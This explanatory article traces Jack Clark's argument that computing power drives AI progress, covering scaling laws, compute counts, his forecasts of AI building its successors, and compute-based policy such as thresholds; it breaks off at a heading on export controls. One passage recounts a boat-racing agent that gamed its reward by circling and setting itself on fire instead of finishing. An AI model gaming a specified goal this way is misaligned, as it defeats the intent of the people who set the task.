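# Jack Clark's view that computing power drives AI progress

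## What does it mean to say that compute drives AI progress?

Jack Clark is a British former journalist, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic and the author of Import AI, a weekly newsletter on AI research. He argues that AI systems improve mainly because their developers give them more computing power and more data. He came to the subject through data centres. *Ex-Bloomberg reporter joins artificial intelligence company* (Roush, 2016) reports that Clark covered data systems and cloud networks for The Register, a technology news site, before moving to Bloomberg in 2014, where he came to cover Google and AI. He published the first issue of *Import AI* (2016) on 1 August 2016 and announced in the fourth, three weeks later, that he had joined the AI laboratory OpenAI as strategy and communications director. He later became its policy director, then co-founded Anthropic in 2021, and has kept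 writing the newsletter throughout. He also has a large financial interest in the question. *British-born Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is a multi-billionaire* (Lake, 2026) cites a Forbes estimate of $23.3 billion for his fortune after Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026.

### Counting compute

In AI, "compute" means the computing power used to train or run a system. Researchers usually measure it by counting arithmetic operations. One addition or multiplication of decimal numbers is a FLOP, short for floating-point operation. Because the totals are huge, much of the early literature uses a larger unit, the petaflop/s-day. A machine performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second does one petaflop/s-day of work in a day, or about 10<sup>20</sup> operations.

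Most of the argument concerns training, the stage at which a program adjusts a neural network's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) until its outputs fit a large body of examples. For a language model the examples are text, cut into words and pieces of words called tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give a rule of thumb for the cost:

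$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. The factor of six arises because, for every token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter. Training a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text therefore takes about 1.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, or 1.4 petaflop/s-days.

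Test-time compute is the computing power a trained model uses to answer a question, and a developer can increase it without retraining the model. "Scaling" means improving systems by increasing compute, data and model size while keeping the basic method largely the same.

### Three claims in one phrase

People who say that compute drives AI progress may mean that it is necessary for progress, that it is the largest single cause, or that it is enough by itself. Some of these claims are much stronger than others, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

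The modest claim is that more compute is necessary for progress. If developers could get no more of it, the best systems would stop improving or improve much more slowly. New ideas and new data could be necessary too. The claim holds up better for record-setting systems than for the ideas inside them, because inventing a method can take very little compute. OpenAI's researchers once listed important results that had used little compute, including the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the network design behind most of today's language models. The paper's training run took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, while an automated search for network designs from the same period took between 22 and 31.

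Calling compute the largest cause of AI progress compares it with other causes, so facts about compute alone cannot establish the claim. Someone also has to measure how much improvements in algorithms and data contributed over the same years. The causes also interact, which makes their contributions hard to separate. If a new training technique lets a developer spread one run across a hundred times as many chips, and the resulting model is much better, the improvement could be credited to either the chips or the technique, with no arithmetical reason to prefer one over the other.

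The strong claim, that compute is enough, is hard to defend literally because a language model also needs data to learn from. The version worth debating is that present methods, given enough compute and the data to go with it, would reach the level of ability in question without another breakthrough.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), made the best-known general argument that compute drives AI progress in *The Bitter Lesson* (March 2019). He concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation beat methods built on human knowledge by a large margin.

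The argument has four steps. Researchers try to build what they know into their systems. This always helps in the short term, and they find it satisfying. In the long run the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge starts to hinder progress. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, scaling up computation through search (trying out very many possibilities) and learning (adjusting the system from data or experience).

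The argument rests on the price of a unit of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. A typical research project is too short for its members to notice the change, so compute looks fixed to them, and adding human knowledge looks like about the only way to improve a system. Over a slightly longer period, massively more compute becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake those that cannot. Sutton grants that relying on human knowledge and relying on compute need not conflict in principle, but he thinks they do in practice. Time spent on one takes away from the other, and systems full of human knowledge tend to be complicated in ways that make them harder to scale.

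Chess is his clearest example. The program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, using special hardware and software. Most computer-chess researchers had been working on methods that drew on human understanding of the game, and they took the result badly. They said that brute force had won this time, but that it was not a general strategy and not how people played.

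Go followed about 20 years later. According to Sutton, researchers had put enormous effort into avoiding search by using human knowledge or the game's special features, and all of it proved irrelevant or worse once others applied search at scale. Learning mattered more in Go than it had in the 1997 chess program. A Go program can play against itself to learn a value function, which estimates how good a position is. Self-play turns compute into experience, and Clark (2025) explains the Go program AlphaGo's victory the same way in *Import AI 431*.

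Sutton picked these cases, which also include speech recognition and computer vision, and in all of them the methods that made better use of growing compute won. He does not look for fields where extra compute achieved little. The cases also do not show that compute is enough, since people had to devise the search procedures and the self-play, and Sutton himself wants researchers to keep building in methods that can discover things. He claims that compute is the largest cause of progress over decades, provided that researchers have methods that can use it as it becomes available.

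### OpenAI's count of training compute

Sutton gave no figures, but Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez had published figures about ten months earlier in OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018). The analysis is theirs, though they thank Clark, who was working at OpenAI by then, for his help.

They counted the operations used to train a single model, rather than the speed of a chip or the size of a data centre, because they thought this number was the most likely to track how powerful the best models were. Their sample consisted of well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time and were published with enough detail for an estimate. Where they could, they counted operations directly from the design of the network. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by the training time and by an assumed speed of about a third of the chips' peak. For AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network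 that opened the current period of AI, they used both methods and got 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. They generally aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three.

An error of that size hardly matters next to the trend. Between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a Go program of 2017, the compute used in the largest training runs rose more than 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. That is about 18 doublings in a little over five years. Moore's law, the historical pace of improvement in computer chips, has a doubling time of about two years and would have produced a sevenfold rise. The post first gave doubling times of 3.5 months for training compute and 18 months for Moore's law, and AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* still gives those figures.

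The falling prices in Sutton's premise explain only a small part of the gap between seven and 300,000. According to OpenAI, custom chips helped, but the main cause was that researchers kept finding ways to run more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. The growth in compute from 2012 onwards therefore came largely from engineering and spending. An addendum that extends the data back to 1959 supports this reading because it shows that compute in notable systems doubled about every two years before 2012, roughly in line with Moore's law.

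Amodei and Hernandez name three factors behind the advance of AI: algorithmic innovation, data, and the compute available for training. They say they measured compute because it is "unusually quantifiable", whereas the other two are hard to track. Their chart plots compute against date and doesn't include how well the systems performed, so it shows that compute grew extremely fast but not how much of the progress it caused.

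### The scaling law of 2020

Kaplan and colleagues supplied the missing measurement, at least for language models. All ten worked at OpenAI or with it, and they again thank Clark only for comments. They trained Transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text, and measured each model's loss on text it had not seen.

Loss is a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. If the model gave the token that actually came next a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p, and the figure for the whole model is the average over many tokens. A perfect predictor would score zero. The team found that the loss falls as a power law in compute:

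$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}, \quad \text{so} \quad L \propto C^{-0.05}$$

The constant C<sub>c</sub> depends on details such as how text is split into tokens and has no deeper meaning. The exponent determines how quickly the loss falls as compute grows. Multiplying compute by ten multiplies the loss by 10<sup>−0.05</sup>, or about 0.89, a fall of 11 per cent. With the constant the team fitted, a model trained with one petaflop/s-day should have a loss of about 2.66, equivalent to giving the correct next token a typical probability of 7 per cent. With ten petaflop/s-days, the loss drops to about 2.37 and the probability rises to a little over 9 per cent.

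This curve is shallow, since halving the loss takes 2<sup>20</sup> times the compute, or about a million. If the whole 300,000-fold rise from 2012 to 2018 had gone into one language model that followed the law, it would have cut the loss by slightly less than half. People were impressed by the curve's regularity. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the points lay close to a straight line over many orders of magnitude, so a laboratory could train small models, extend the line and estimate how well a far more expensive model would perform before paying for it.

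The law also has conditions that bear on the claim that compute is enough. It holds only for a model of the best size for its compute budget, trained on plenty of data. If either model size or data stays fixed while the other grows, returns diminish. The network's design mattered surprisingly little. When the team varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40, the loss changed only slightly. That fits Sutton's argument, though these were variations within one architecture, which human researchers had invented three years before.

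Kaplan and colleagues advised spending most of a growing compute budget on bigger models. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model about 5.4 times larger and only 1.9 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and found that model size and data should instead grow in equal proportion. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced much of the disagreement to the small models Kaplan's team used and the way it counted parameters.

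Nobody derived the law from first principles. Kaplan and colleagues admitted that they had no solid theoretical understanding of it, which made it hard to say when to trust it. They knew that it had to fail somewhere, because language is partly unpredictable and so no model can bring the loss to zero. Their equations began to contradict one another at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, still treats such laws as local empirical models, because different experiments give different slopes.

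The larger gap is between loss and ability. Loss is an average over every token in the test text, and most tokens have nothing to do with any particular skill. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on doing a sum correctly. If a model went from hopeless to perfect at sums, and its loss on those tokens fell from 5 to 0, its average loss would fall by 0.0005, too little to notice on the graph. Kaplan and colleagues compared this problem to economic growth, where a smooth aggregate curve doesn't show which technologies produced it. A forecaster who knew the law exactly could predict the loss of a model with a hundred times the compute without being able to tell whether it would write working programs.

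The law also doesn't predict when models will reach a given loss. It relates loss to compute, so predicting a date requires an assumption about how fast developers will add compute. Amodei and Hernandez thought it would be a mistake to be confident that their trend would stop in the short term, but they did not think past trends could show how long it would last.

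## What has Jack Clark argued about compute, and how has his view changed?

Clark did not argue in his early newsletters that compute drives AI progress. In 2016 he named computation as one of two things AI laboratories would compete over, but he focused on the other. In 2019 he was still asking what would follow if compute were the main cause of progress. By October 2025 he told an audience that he saw no technical obstacle to further progress as long as developers kept supplying the resources. In 2026 he added that AI systems would probably soon be able to do the developers' work too.

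### 2016: somewhere for agents to practise

In early December 2016 OpenAI released Universe, a software platform on which AI systems could practise using games, websites and other applications. Clark, who had joined the company a few months earlier, wrote in issue 19 that the time OpenAI had put into Universe suggested the new strategic battleground was "about environments and computation, rather than static datasets". He thought the common view at the time, that data was the crucial resource, had been true while researchers mostly trained programs to label fixed examples. They were now moving on to agents, programs that take actions and learn from the results, and so need an environment to act in.

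Almost all the rest of the passage is about environments. Clark wrote that the "new key component" was a laboratory's ability to find or build many rich ones. He used this to explain several rivals' projects, including DeepMind's partnership with the games company Blizzard on StarCraft II and Microsoft's use of Minecraft. He did not say how much computation agents would need, or what more of it would achieve. He was also announcing his own employer's collection of environments. Elsewhere in the issue he reported that Japan hoped to jump-start an AI industry with a 130-petaflop supercomputer, when the world's fastest machine reached 93. He attributed the idea to Japan without endorsing it ("or so believes Japan") and noted that the country lagged in software.

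Later that month, in issue 21, he asked when AI progress would slow. The economics paper *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* had reported that breakthroughs become rarer as fields such as semiconductors and drug design mature, even though companies keep spending more on research. Clark did not know whether AI was near the beginning, middle or end of that process. So far it seemed to be speeding up, and well-funded groups often made similar breakthroughs at about the same time. But nobody knew how large the whole problem was or how the big ideas were spread across disciplines, and he asked readers to email him if they had a better way to judge. Computing power would have been an obvious thing to examine for someone who already thought it drove progress, but Clark mentioned chips only as an example of a maturing field, because Intel was struggling to keep shrinking its transistors.

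### 2017 to 2019: who can afford to take part

By April 2017, Clark was giving compute more weight. He wrote in *Import AI Newsletter 39* that AI development required vast computational resources, a lot of money and expertise. That makes compute necessary for progress, but not necessarily the largest cause. He was more interested in who would benefit. Amazon, Microsoft and Google already had the machines, and they had a strong incentive to sell extra services on top of them and none to offer computing power as a commodity. He wished that researchers could "control the proverbial means of production for AI", and pointed to Morpheo and Golem, two young projects meant to pool computers across the internet.

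In May 2018 Amodei and Hernandez published OpenAI's count of training compute. Clark did not discuss it in issue 95, published the same month, and his comments there credit data and human design at least as much as computation. Google's Smart Compose, which suggests text as people write emails, showed Clark how much simple components could achieve with "a scalable technique and a truly massive dataset". He was warier of a game-playing system from the University of Pittsburgh and the Chinese company Tencent. Its designers had reduced the state of the game to 41 numbers, such as the positions and health of the characters, and he objected that they had not acknowledged how much human ingenuity went into choosing those numbers.

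By December 2018 he was describing compute as something that divided researchers. Reviewers for ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had rejected a DeepMind paper on a lip-reading system that beat earlier ones by a wide margin. One reviewer praised the engineering but could not see how others would build on it. Clark saw a growing tension between "small compute" researchers, many of them at universities, who invented new algorithms and tested them on modest datasets, and "big compute" researchers, mostly at companies, who scaled algorithms up.

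A week later Clark's *Import AI 127* (2018) included an item by a guest writer, Matthew van der Merwe, on two sceptical responses to OpenAI's count. Ryan Carey and Ben Garfinkel had pointed out that the cost of the largest experiments was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. At that rate a single experiment would cost about 1 per cent of US GDP within five or six years, so the trend could not last. They also argued that the count gave less reason for optimism about AI. If the progress already seen had taken far more compute than people had realised, then each unit of compute had produced less improvement than they had assumed. Clark edited the item and added no reply.

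The next spring he came closer to a general claim. In *Import AI 133*, Clark (2019) reported the view of long-time hardware researchers that physical limits would keep general-purpose chips from getting dramatically faster, and so new kinds of chip would flourish. This bears on the bitter lesson, which depends on computation continuing to get cheaper. When Sutton published his essay in March, Clark summarised it without criticism in *Import AI 138*. He then wrote that if "compute is the main thing that unlocks new AI capabilities", the strategic and geopolitical landscape of AI research would rearrange itself around compute. He did not assert that the condition was true, although he had worked for more than two years alongside the people who were collecting the best evidence for it.

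Another item in the same issue shows compute starting to substitute for the other ingredients. Researchers at the University of Southern California trained a drone flight controller in a simulator, adding random noise to prepare it for the real world, and then used it to fly several different drones. Clark commented that researchers could increasingly use computers in place of costly real-world data. In 2016 he had listed environments and computation as separate assets, but a simulator is an environment that runs on computation, so a laboratory with enough computation can make many of its own environments.

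### 2020 to early 2025: predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

OpenAI's scaling law, followed in 2020 by its 175-billion-parameter language model GPT-3, gave much stronger grounds for Clark's condition. Clark co-authored the GPT-3 paper. After leaving OpenAI to co-found Anthropic, he wrote *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) with Deep Ganguli and other colleagues. Its main point was that developers can predict a larger model's overall loss, but not which particular things it will be able to do.

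Their clearest example is adding three-digit numbers. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 per cent of the sums right. A version with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and the full model got 80 per cent. Extrapolating from the small models would have suggested that a large one would also fail at arithmetic. Ganguli, Clark and their colleagues thought the combination of predictable loss and unpredictable behaviour was awkward for society. Predictable loss makes it safer to invest in a bigger model, so companies build them quickly, but nobody can be sure beforehand what the models will do once people use them.

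Clark was less careful three years later, when he attached dates to particular abilities. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *8th March 2025*, quoted Clark's prediction to Politico that AI systems would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners intellectually by late 2026 or early 2027. Clark was more cautious about the economic results. The introduction to Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)* (2025), an interview from the same month, reports that he forecast growth of 3 to 5 per cent, rather than the 20 to 30 per cent some optimists expected, because the physical world is slow to change. It adds that he had repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

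### October 2025: the sceptic gives in

Clark made that record of underestimation the centre of "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", a speech he gave at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley, and printed in issue 431. He argued from his own experience. As a journalist he had watched technology companies build huge data centres and write software that let the machines work as a single computer. In 2012 a neural network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin, mainly, according to Clark, because its makers had used more data and more compute than anyone before them. AlphaGo then used compute to play Go against itself for the equivalent of thousands of years. At OpenAI he saw colleagues apply more and more compute to problems, which led to GPT-1 and GPT-2. He and Amodei felt they could see the path to transformative AI, and AI systems then improved as the scaling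 laws had predicted.

He described himself as "wired for skepticism" by personality and by his training as a journalist, but said he had to admit defeat after a decade of seeing "wild new capabilities emerging as a consequence of computational scale". He saw no technical blockers ahead and called the technology "broadly unencumbered, as long as we give it the resources it needs". Developers were supplying those resources, spending tens of billions of dollars on AI training infrastructure that year, and he expected them to spend hundreds of billions the next. This is close to claiming that compute is enough. He still made progress conditional on resources, but he dropped the "if" he had used in 2019.

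The history makes it reasonable to expect progress from more compute by default, and to ask sceptics for evidence that it won't come. Images, Go and language are very different problems, and in each of them the systems that used far more compute pulled ahead. A sceptic who had expected every large increase in compute to disappoint would have been wrong many times by 2025.

But the methods in Clark's examples changed as compute grew. The ImageNet winner was a deep network trained on labelled photographs. AlphaGo combined neural networks with search and self-play, and the GPT models used the Transformer, which did not exist when AlphaGo won. More compute alone would not have turned the 2012 network into a chatbot. So the record fits two beliefs about the future. Present methods may be enough from here on, or researchers may keep finding new ones about as fast as they need them. The second belief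 depends on how many big ideas remain and how hard they are to find. Clark said in 2016 that nobody knew this, and he did not return to the question in the speech.

He also chose cases that worked. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the summary of the 2018 count, includes the warning that massive compute "sometimes just exposes the shortcomings of our current algorithms". The speech contains what looks like an example, an agent Clark and Amodei wrote about in 2016 that had learned to play a boat-racing game. It never finished the race, because it could score more points by driving in circles, hitting the same targets and setting itself on fire. Clark told the story to explain why he was afraid of badly specified goals. It also bears on his optimism, since more training would presumably have made the agent better at circling.

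The spending figures show that the people who run the laboratories believe the forecast, and they make it more likely that the models will get the resources, but they are not evidence of what those resources will produce.

### 2026: AI that helps to build AI

Clark had said in Berkeley that AI was improving "bits of the next AI". In May 2026, in *Import AI 455*, he estimated about a 60 per cent chance that a leading model would be able to train its own successor without human help by the end of 2028, and a 30 per cent chance for 2027 (Clark, 2026).

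Clark bases this forecast on his fullest account of how compute produces progress. Occasionally, he wrote, somebody has an idea that makes AI much more efficient, such as the Transformer. The rest of the time, researchers take a system that works well, scale up the data or compute, see what breaks, find an engineering fix and scale it up again. If most progress comes from that loop, and AI systems learn to do the engineering, they can push AI forward without radical ideas of their own, though more slowly than if they had them.

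He drew his evidence from public benchmarks. METR, a group that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a system can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. That length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in early 2026. Some of the other results show that AI systems can help get more out of existing compute. Anthropic gives its models a program that trains a small language model on ordinary processors and tells them to make it run faster. The best model achieved a speed-up of 2.9 times in May 2025, and one reached 52 times in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of four times. AI systems have also improved at writing kernels, the low-level code that determines how much useful work a chip does. Better kernels let a laboratory do more training on the chips it already owns.

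AI systems were weaker at other parts of the job. When researchers asked them to train small open models further for particular tests, the best results were 25 to 28 per cent, against 51 per cent for versions trained by human experts. Clark also doubted that AI could yet come up with radical new ideas, though he thought it might if scaling continued. He found it a slightly bad sign that people still cite AlphaGo's Move 37, by then ten years old, as the great example of machine creativity. Because of this doubt, he put the chance for 2027 at only 30 per cent. If it had not happened by the end of 2028, he wrote, that would reveal "some fundamental deficiency within the current technological paradigm", and people would have to invent something new. He had seen no technical blockers in October, but seven months later he was naming a possible one.

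The argument has a gap concerning compute, because automating engineers does not add chips to run their experiments. If a research team spends half its time writing and fixing code and the other half waiting for training runs, AI that did the coding instantly would make the team twice as fast. Any further speedup would require either more chips or less compute per experiment. Clark applied similar reasoning to the wider economy in the same essay, where he expected fast digital work to be held up by slow steps such as drug trials, but he did not apply it to AI research.

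Anthropic's figures have the same weakness. Fortune (2026) reported on a post in which Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro wrote that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was producing more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its codebase. Engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Research need not have increased as much as code output, and Favaro and Clark said that AI could not yet design and train its own successors. Still, Clark answered the question he had put to his readers in 2016 when he told Axios that AI progress was "going to speed up in coming years rather than stay the same, or diminish" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, 2026).

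He had restated the older argument in a lecture at Oxford in May. In *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026) said that performance grows "somewhat predictably" with compute and data, and that "some amount of future progress is already locked in" because companies were already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing facilities. The spending locks in the machines, but progress follows only if performance continues to grow with compute and data. He then gave compute a larger role than in any of his earlier statements. He expected economic and scientific activity to depend directly on how much computation and energy people put into it, and computers to be scarce for years.

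That idea helps explain the Per Jacobsson lecture, which Clark gave at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in Bangkok on 17 October 2026. He told the audience that the singularity had begun, meaning a period in which AI speeds up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up. As evidence, Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 477* that AI had contributed to solutions of longstanding mathematical problems, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, that biologists had used it to design viruses from scratch, and that it was running laboratory equipment remotely. He was most impressed that all of this came from the same underlying technology. He also returned to the economists' finding that had troubled him in 2016, that for half a century countries had employed more and more researchers and got less from each. He said AI could change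 that because it can extend and automate researchers' work.

A Chinese profile, 字母榜's *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中奇点* (2026), reports that Clark suggested a billion virtual scientists might join the world's roughly ten million researchers, with one person leading hundreds or thousands of them at a time. Each virtual scientist is a running copy of a trained model and uses test-time compute for as long as it works. Compute therefore matters both in training, where it helps determine how capable each copy is, and in use, where the supply of chips limits how many copies can work at once.

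His economic forecast had also risen. According to 财联社's *Anthropic联合创始人：AI有望令美国GDP提升近50% 但恐超出人类掌控* (2026), a Chinese news agency's report on the lecture, he cited an internal Anthropic model in which US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030, from a little over $30 trillion. That is growth of 9 or 10 per cent a year, about twice the top of the range he had given in March 2025. Continued AI improvement is an assumption of the model, so the projection is not evidence for it.

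In a later newsletter, *Import AI 482*, Clark described AscendGYM, a Chinese benchmark for AI systems that write kernels for Huawei's chips, as something that would help China do "its own form of RSI", or recursive self-improvement. US export controls keep Chinese organisations from buying the best American chips. If AI can write code that gets more out of weaker chips, counting a country's chips will underestimate what its laboratories can do.

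## What policies has Clark drawn from the importance of compute?

Compute is easier to measure than ideas or data, because chips are physical objects that a few companies make and developers install by the thousand in large buildings. If compute is also the main input to AI progress, a government that knows where the chips are can estimate who can build the most powerful systems. It can also supply chips to some people and withhold them from others. Clark has written or testified about all these options since 2021, though he has supported some more firmly than others.

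The leading AI companies hold less of the world's compute than this reasoning may suggest. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and the laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half, so a government that monitored only those five would miss a great many chips.

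### Measuring AI development

Clark's earliest detailed proposal was that governments should measure AI continuously, instead of convening experts each time a new product surprised them. He made it with Jess Whittlestone, then a researcher at the University of Cambridge, in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021). Compute was one of many things they wanted measured, along with bias in face recognition and the progress of robots. They wanted officials to track how much talent, data and computing power each organisation controls, so that policymakers would know whom they might need to regulate. They also suggested working out from research papers how much compute each result had taken. If experiments in some field became ten or a hundred times more expensive, a government could then make sure that some publicly funded researchers could still afford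 them.

The proposal required little of companies. Governments would study published research and products on sale, and Whittlestone and Clark said they were not advocating "privileged access to internal IP". The measurements would therefore depend on what companies chose to publish, as OpenAI's 2018 count had, and companies later became more secretive. By December 2026, Ritchie was asking AI companies to publish the training compute of each model (*AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, 2026). She argued that they could do so at once because they already know the number.

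In September 2026, Anthropic published figures from inside the company in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The post covers how much AI research AI itself performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright wrote it and Clark set the research direction, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026). Earlier that month, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called on AI developers to coordinate a slowdown. Anthropic included compute because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" and so could become a tool for coordinating one, according to Wheatley (2026) in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*.

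In the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, safety work took about 6 per cent of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development. Reports disagree about what a second figure for that week, 12 per cent, measures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives it as the share of research compute that went to AI-led work, while the Korean summary gives it as safety's share within AI-led work.

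IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that safety research usually needs less compute than training a leading model, so safety's share of research compute doesn't show how much effort goes into safety. That is a fair caution about the size of the share, but a change over several years would still be informative. A single week's figure is less useful, because a large training run could double total research compute and halve safety's share without anyone cutting safety work.

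Deciding what counts as safety is harder. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, think the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect classification and prefer to count doubtful work as capabilities research. Companies would also have a motive to mislabel their work if limits on research depended on the figures. Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, want independent auditors to verify regular disclosures, after which companies would move compute away from making models more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), they roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15 per cent of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They concede that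 basic logging and classification would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, but think further auditing could reduce the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried to cheat.

Auditors also need permission to publish what they find. METR had unusually deep access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but outsiders must largely take them on trust.

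Whittlestone and Clark had foreseen part of this difficulty, warning that without active government involvement, industry might capture the standards for assessing AI and "mark their own work". Anthropic's figures come from measuring itself, although it plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk teams. A legal duty to report would depend less on companies' goodwill. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, calls for mandatory reporting of AI capabilities and hardware stockpiles. That would put governments in charge, as Whittlestone and Clark wanted in 2021, but only by requiring the inside information that they had told governments to do without.

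### Public computing for researchers

Clark has also asked the US government to supply compute. In September 2022 he told a Senate committee that Anthropic firmly supported the National AI Research Resource, a proposed public computing facility for academics. Clark (2022), in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, argued for it on the grounds that universities ran most large AI experiments from the 1960s until 2010, but the largest experiments then outgrew university budgets and companies came to run the vast majority of them. Canada had been giving its academics more compute since the mid-2010s, but new applications were growing by more than 10 per cent a year and demand still exceeded supply.

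Clark expected companies to stay ahead, but he wanted academics to get "sufficiently close" to the frontier to check the safety of leading systems and develop ideas that industry had neglected. He also addressed the objection that, with so many companies already building AI, the government could spend its money elsewhere. He argued that a public facility could test ideas too immature for industry and apply AI to neglected problems such as farm management. It would also let people decide in public which large experiments to allow, a question most companies settle in private.

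The National Science Foundation started a pilot of the facility in January 2024, but company spending on compute has since grown many times over. When Clark testified, training a leading model cost millions to tens of millions of dollars. The official task force on the facility proposed a budget of $2.6 billion over six years. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You, reports that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Much of a company's compute serves customers, so this isn't a comparison of research budgets. Even so, a public facility of the proposed size could not give academics enough compute to train models close to the frontier. It could still help them study models that others have trained, which takes far less compute, if the companies give them access.

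### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law places duties on a developer. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to notify the US government and report their safety tests. It set a lower threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's frontier AI law, passed that September, also uses 10<sup>26</sup>. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP poses systemic risk, and requires its developer to assess and reduce that risk.

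Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, converted these numbers into money. He did not propose either threshold in the essay. He wanted to know which companies they would affect. The calculation is:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{threshold in FLOP}}{\text{peak speed} \times \text{efficiency} \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

For Nvidia's H100 chip he assumed a peak of 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second with 8-bit numbers, 40 per cent efficiency and a price of $2 an hour. At that efficiency, each chip does 2.88 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations an hour. For the older A100 he assumed 3.12 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second with 16-bit numbers, 60 per cent efficiency and $0.80 an hour.

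| | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chip-hours | 3.5 million | 34.7 million |
| H100 cost | $6.9 million | $69 million |
| H100 cost plus half again for bugs and failures | $10.4 million | $104 million |
| A100 chip-hours | 14.8 million | 148 million |
| A100 cost, without that allowance | $11.9 million | $119 million |

The result depends heavily on its assumptions. An H100 runs at about half the speed with 16-bit numbers, so a developer who could not train in 8-bit would pay about twice as much. The figures also leave out salaries, data and earlier experiments. But they were good enough for Clark's purpose. Very few companies had spent $100 million on one training run by March 2024, while many had spent more than $10 million, probably including the French company Mistral. He predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies and systems than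 it expected.

Fixed thresholds also cover more companies as budgets grow. In late 2026, Anthropic was spending nearly $40 billion a year, or about $110 million a day. At Clark's 2024 prices, that would pay for a 10<sup>26</sup> run roughly every day.

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, objected to relying on training compute. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Better data and training methods let small models match older, larger ones. Developers can also improve a finished model with tools or test-time compute, which don't count towards its training compute. She concluded that governments' existing thresholds would probably fail to reduce risk. She recommended thresholds that adjust over time and an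 index combining compute with other measures.

Defenders can reply that a threshold decides only which models to examine. A developer knows roughly how much compute a run will use before it starts, when there is no model to test yet. If a large model turns out to be harmless, the result is some unnecessary testing. This reply is weaker for dangerous models below the threshold, and DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, offers an example. Its V3 model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the company's technical report. By the 6ND rule, that training took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. DeepSeek built its R1 reasoning model on V3. Clark told Congress in 2025 that DeepSeek's systems showed the same risks as Anthropic's without the safeguards. On his own account, then, a model could be worrying while well below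 both thresholds. The European Commission can designate smaller models too, but officials need some other way to find them.

### Chip export controls

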